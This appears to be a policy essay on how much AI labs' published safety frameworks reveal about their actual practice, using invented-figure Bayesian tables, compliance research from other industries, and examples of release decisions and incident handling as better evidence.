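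The first premise was therefore doubtful in 2023, when a lab could easily have operated without a framework, but it is much stronger for large labs in late 2026.

### Can a lab adopt a structure without changing its practice?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for governance structures that satisfy regulators without materially changing practices or risks. It concludes that something like this may already be emerging in companies' responsible AI work. That conclusion is tentative, but the second premise only requires that symbolic compliance be possible.

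One could object that a company always faces some penalty for breaking a published promise. A policy brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, sink money into something at the start, accept costs that continue into the future, or pay up front for something that may later earn the money back. A safety framework is the first kind. Breaking it can embarrass the company and, in California, lead to a fine.

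A commitment constrains a lab only if somebody can tell when the lab has broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study that scored twelve frameworks, found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. A lab that says it "may consider" a pause can continue training without breaking its commitment. The study also found it unclear who had the final decision.

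*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies running American industrial facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when they were closely watched and not explicitly threatened with sanctions. AI labs now have more people watching them, which should help. But a company that writes its first safety framework today does so under threat of a fine, so its framework is probably a weaker sign of good practice than one written voluntarily in 2023.

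### How much of the practice can outsiders see?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies complied with their frameworks. They gave three reasons: most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standardized external audits existed.

Older industries have the same problem. Garrett and Mitchell's *Testing Compliance* (2020) examined what the hundred largest American companies disclosed about their efforts to obey the law. Almost all described an extensive compliance apparatus, but few disclosed any systematic attempt to find out whether it worked. Garrett and Mitchell think this is rational. A test that reveals misconduct creates a record that prosecutors and litigants can use, so managers who sincerely hope that a programme works may prefer not to check, leaving even insiders unsure how well practice matches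 policy.

This premise has weakened since February, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which now have outside assessors working inside them. But the assessors learn about practice by examining it directly, so their work doesn't make the framework better evidence of practice. Someone who has read METR's review of Anthropic should rely on the review and give the framework's existence very little additional weight. Most of the other companies with frameworks have no comparable arrangement.

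### The argument in numbers

When most labs have a safety structure, its presence can tell an outsider little about a lab's practice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 of 1,000 labs have practices that match their policies. An outsider who knows nothing else about a lab should put the chance of a match at 40 percent. Suppose also that 98 percent of the matching labs and 90 percent of the others have a safety framework. That makes 392 matching labs and 540 others with a framework, so learning that a lab has one raises the chance of a match only to about 42 percent.

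The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. A ratio of 1 would mean that the framework carried no information.

Suppose also that 50 percent of the matching labs adopted their framework early, compared with 10 percent of the others.

| What the outsider learns | Matching labs | Other labs | Chance that practice matches policy |
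|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400 | 600 | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
| The lab has a framework | 98% of 400 = 392 | 90% of 600 = 540 | 392 ÷ 932 = 42% |
| The lab has no framework | 2% of 400 = 8 | 10% of 600 = 60 | 8 ÷ 68 = 12% |
| The lab adopted early | 50% of 400 = 200 | 10% of 600 = 60 | 200 ÷ 260 = 77% |
| The lab adopted late | 392 − 200 = 192 | 540 − 60 = 480 | 192 ÷ 672 = 29% |

Learning that a lab has a framework adds only two percentage points to the chance that its practice matches, while learning that it has none subtracts 28. Almost every lab has a framework, so an outsider learns little from finding one. An outsider learns more from a missing framework, which is unusual and, in this example, five times as common among labs whose practice doesn't match as among those whose practice does.

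The figure for labs without a framework is fragile because it depends on a few unusual cases. If 95 percent of matching labs had a framework instead of 98 percent, 20 of them would lack one instead of 8. The chance that a lab without a framework is a matching lab would then be 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percent, about twice as high.

A company may have an innocent reason for lacking a framework. METR found no framework from Inflection, yet Wang and colleagues gave only Inflection and Google the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. A missing framework is a good reason to ask a company questions, but outsiders should hear its answers before condemning it.

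The bottom two rows of the table show how much timing can matter. Early adoption has a likelihood ratio of 5 and late adoption a ratio of 0.6, so the outsider's estimate for a late adopter falls below the initial 40 percent. Learning only that a lab has a framework still raises the estimate slightly, to 42 percent, which is the average for early and late adopters together.

Nobody knows the real rates for AI labs. Short and Toffel's finding about commitments made without a threat suggests that early adopters are more sincere, as does the research on executive pay plans. But if early and late adopters have the same motives, as they did among the American hospitals, the timing of adoption is uninformative and the chance is 42 percent for both.

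Early adoption also becomes less informative over time. Anthropic's decision to publish the first framework is evidence of its leaders' intentions in 2023, but it is weaker evidence about 2026, by which time the company had withdrawn the framework's most demanding part, the promise to pause.

### Shared features and copied sets

A feature that every lab has can't help anyone tell the labs apart. All 16 companies in the White House study earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to the same US government consortium. All 16 also reported what their models could do, which companies would do anyway to attract customers. Fourteen earned full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got it only because they made no models that produce either.

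An outsider comparing labs would learn more from features that vary between them than from features they all share. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study have a process for updating their policies. But only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft briefly mentioned a similar role, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

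For an outsider to learn about a lab's practice from a feature of its safety structure, the feature must vary between labs and be more common among those with good practice. Cohere was one of the few companies to mention a risk executive, yet its framework had the lowest overall score. Labs may also differ for reasons unrelated to safety, such as size.

Another common mistake is to count structures that labs copied together as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a lab has ten safety structures, each with the same likelihood ratio as the framework in the example. If labs had chosen each one independently, an outsider could multiply the ratios:

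(0.98 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 2.34

The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 2.34 gives odds of about 1.56, which is a chance of 1.56 ÷ 2.56, or 61 percent. But if every lab took either all ten structures from one template or none of them, an outsider who has seen the first learns nothing more from the other nine. The ratio then stays at 1.09 and the chance at 42 percent.

Real labs fall between these extremes. They had common templates, and six companies had all nine elements on METR's list, but SaferAI also found many differences in its comparison. An outsider should therefore treat a full set of nine as stronger evidence of good practice than a single element, but much weaker evidence than nine independent signs.

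### Two mistaken conclusions

A framework can be weak evidence of good practice without being evidence of bad practice. In the example, finding a framework slightly raised the chance of good practice. An outsider with good reason to start at 70 percent would end up at 686 ÷ 956, or 72 percent. To show that a lab's framework is only for appearance, a critic needs evidence about that lab, such as a skipped test or a refused request for computing power.

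A safety structure is evidence of carelessness if careless organizations adopt it more often than careful ones. This may have happened in the chemical industry, where companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. The same could happen among AI labs if the least careful ones felt the greatest need to look respectable, but nobody has shown that it has.

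A safety structure can improve practice even if it is a poor signal of it. If the law requires a smoke alarm in every rented flat, a visitor can't use the alarm to tell careful tenants from careless ones, but the alarms still save lives. Suppose a law made all 1,000 imaginary labs adopt a framework, and this raised the number with matching practice from 300 to 400. An outsider couldn't use the framework to tell the labs apart, since they would all have one, but the law would have improved practice at 100 of them.

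A formal measure can change what a company does without being a sign of the company's good intentions. In an example from employment law, Garrett and Mitchell describe a study by Kalev and Dobbin, which found that federal compliance reviews of US government contractors increased the representation of minorities in the companies. The companies hadn't volunteered for these reviews; a government agency imposed them. An AI lab's framework could also change what the lab does through recoupling, as staff and outsiders hold the lab to its words.

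Testing whether a safety structure improves practice requires comparing practice before and after its adoption, as researchers did for diversity programmes, rather than just looking at which labs have one today.

A safety structure can also be good evidence of a lab's practice without affecting that practice. Perhaps the labs that published frameworks early were already careful and would have behaved the same way without them. If so, a law that forced careless labs to publish similar frameworks would make it harder to identify careful labs by their frameworks, without making any lab safer. Legislators who admire the best labs' frameworks should therefore ask whether the frameworks made those labs careful or whether the labs were careful already.

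### Evidence that discriminates better

The most useful evidence is what a careful lab would often produce and a careless one rarely would. The closest to this are records of what a lab spends on safety, which decisions it reverses on safety grounds, and how it handles incidents.

Resource records can show that a lab never gave a policy the means to work. Garrett and Mitchell describe how Wachovia, an American bank, ran software to detect suspicious transactions but adjusted it to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month, because the bank lacked the staff to review more. An outsider who compared the number of transactions with the number of reviewers might have suspected the problem, but knowing only that the bank had a monitoring system would not have been enough. At an AI lab, the equivalent records would show how many people read monitoring alerts, how many days testers had with each model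 and how much computing power safety teams requested and received.

Records of a lab's safety work can reveal neglect more easily than they can prove success. A calendar can show that a lab cut its testing short, but not that the tests could have found a danger. Garrett and Mitchell warn that investing in compliance does not replace checking whether it works. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and OpenAI's figure for the computing power it devotes to monitoring is its own estimate. Internal budgets and records of refused requests would be more convincing evidence.

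**Decisions reversed on safety grounds** are informative because the lab gave up something it wanted. Continuing with invented figures, suppose that 30 percent of the matching labs have a documented case, compared with 5 percent of the others. That is 120 matching labs and 30 others, so a lab with such a case has an 80 percent chance of being a matching lab (120 ÷ 150). For a lab without one, the chance falls only to 33 percent (280 ÷ 850), since most matching labs don't have one either. Because these cases are rare, finding one changes the estimate much more than not finding one, which is the reverse of the pattern for frameworks.

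Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview comes close to such a case. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page document about the model in April 2026 but decided against a broad release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. It gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defences first. A careless lab would seldom hold back its most capable model. However, Anthropic gave up less than if it had abandoned the model, and the decision counts as a reversal only if the company had planned a wider release.

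Outsiders also need to know who made the decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. If so, the limited release is better evidence of the government's caution than of OpenAI's. The best record would include the original launch plan, the safety staff's objection and the change that followed.

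Incident histories help outsiders judge how far to trust a lab's commitments. In their working paper, Toffel and Short compared facilities that had made the same commitment and found strong evidence of improvement among those with clean compliance records, but none among those with more troubled records. Short and Toffel likewise found that companies with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. The same safety framework should therefore be more reassuring at a lab that has handled its past problems well.

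Labs that look harder for incidents find more of them, so the number of incidents alone is a poor measure of a lab's practice. A lab that kept no transcripts might never have found the four intrusions that Anthropic reported. Garrett and Mitchell point out that a sound compliance programme can even expose a company to more lawsuits, because it uncovers weaknesses that others can exploit.

An outsider can learn more by asking who discovered an incident, how long that took and whether the same failure happened again. In September 2026, OpenAI took longer than its 30-minute limit to respond to a monitoring alert, which could have been an early problem with a new procedure. If staff also miss the limit on the next several alerts, it is mainly a formality, but if they meet it each time, it has become part of how the lab works.
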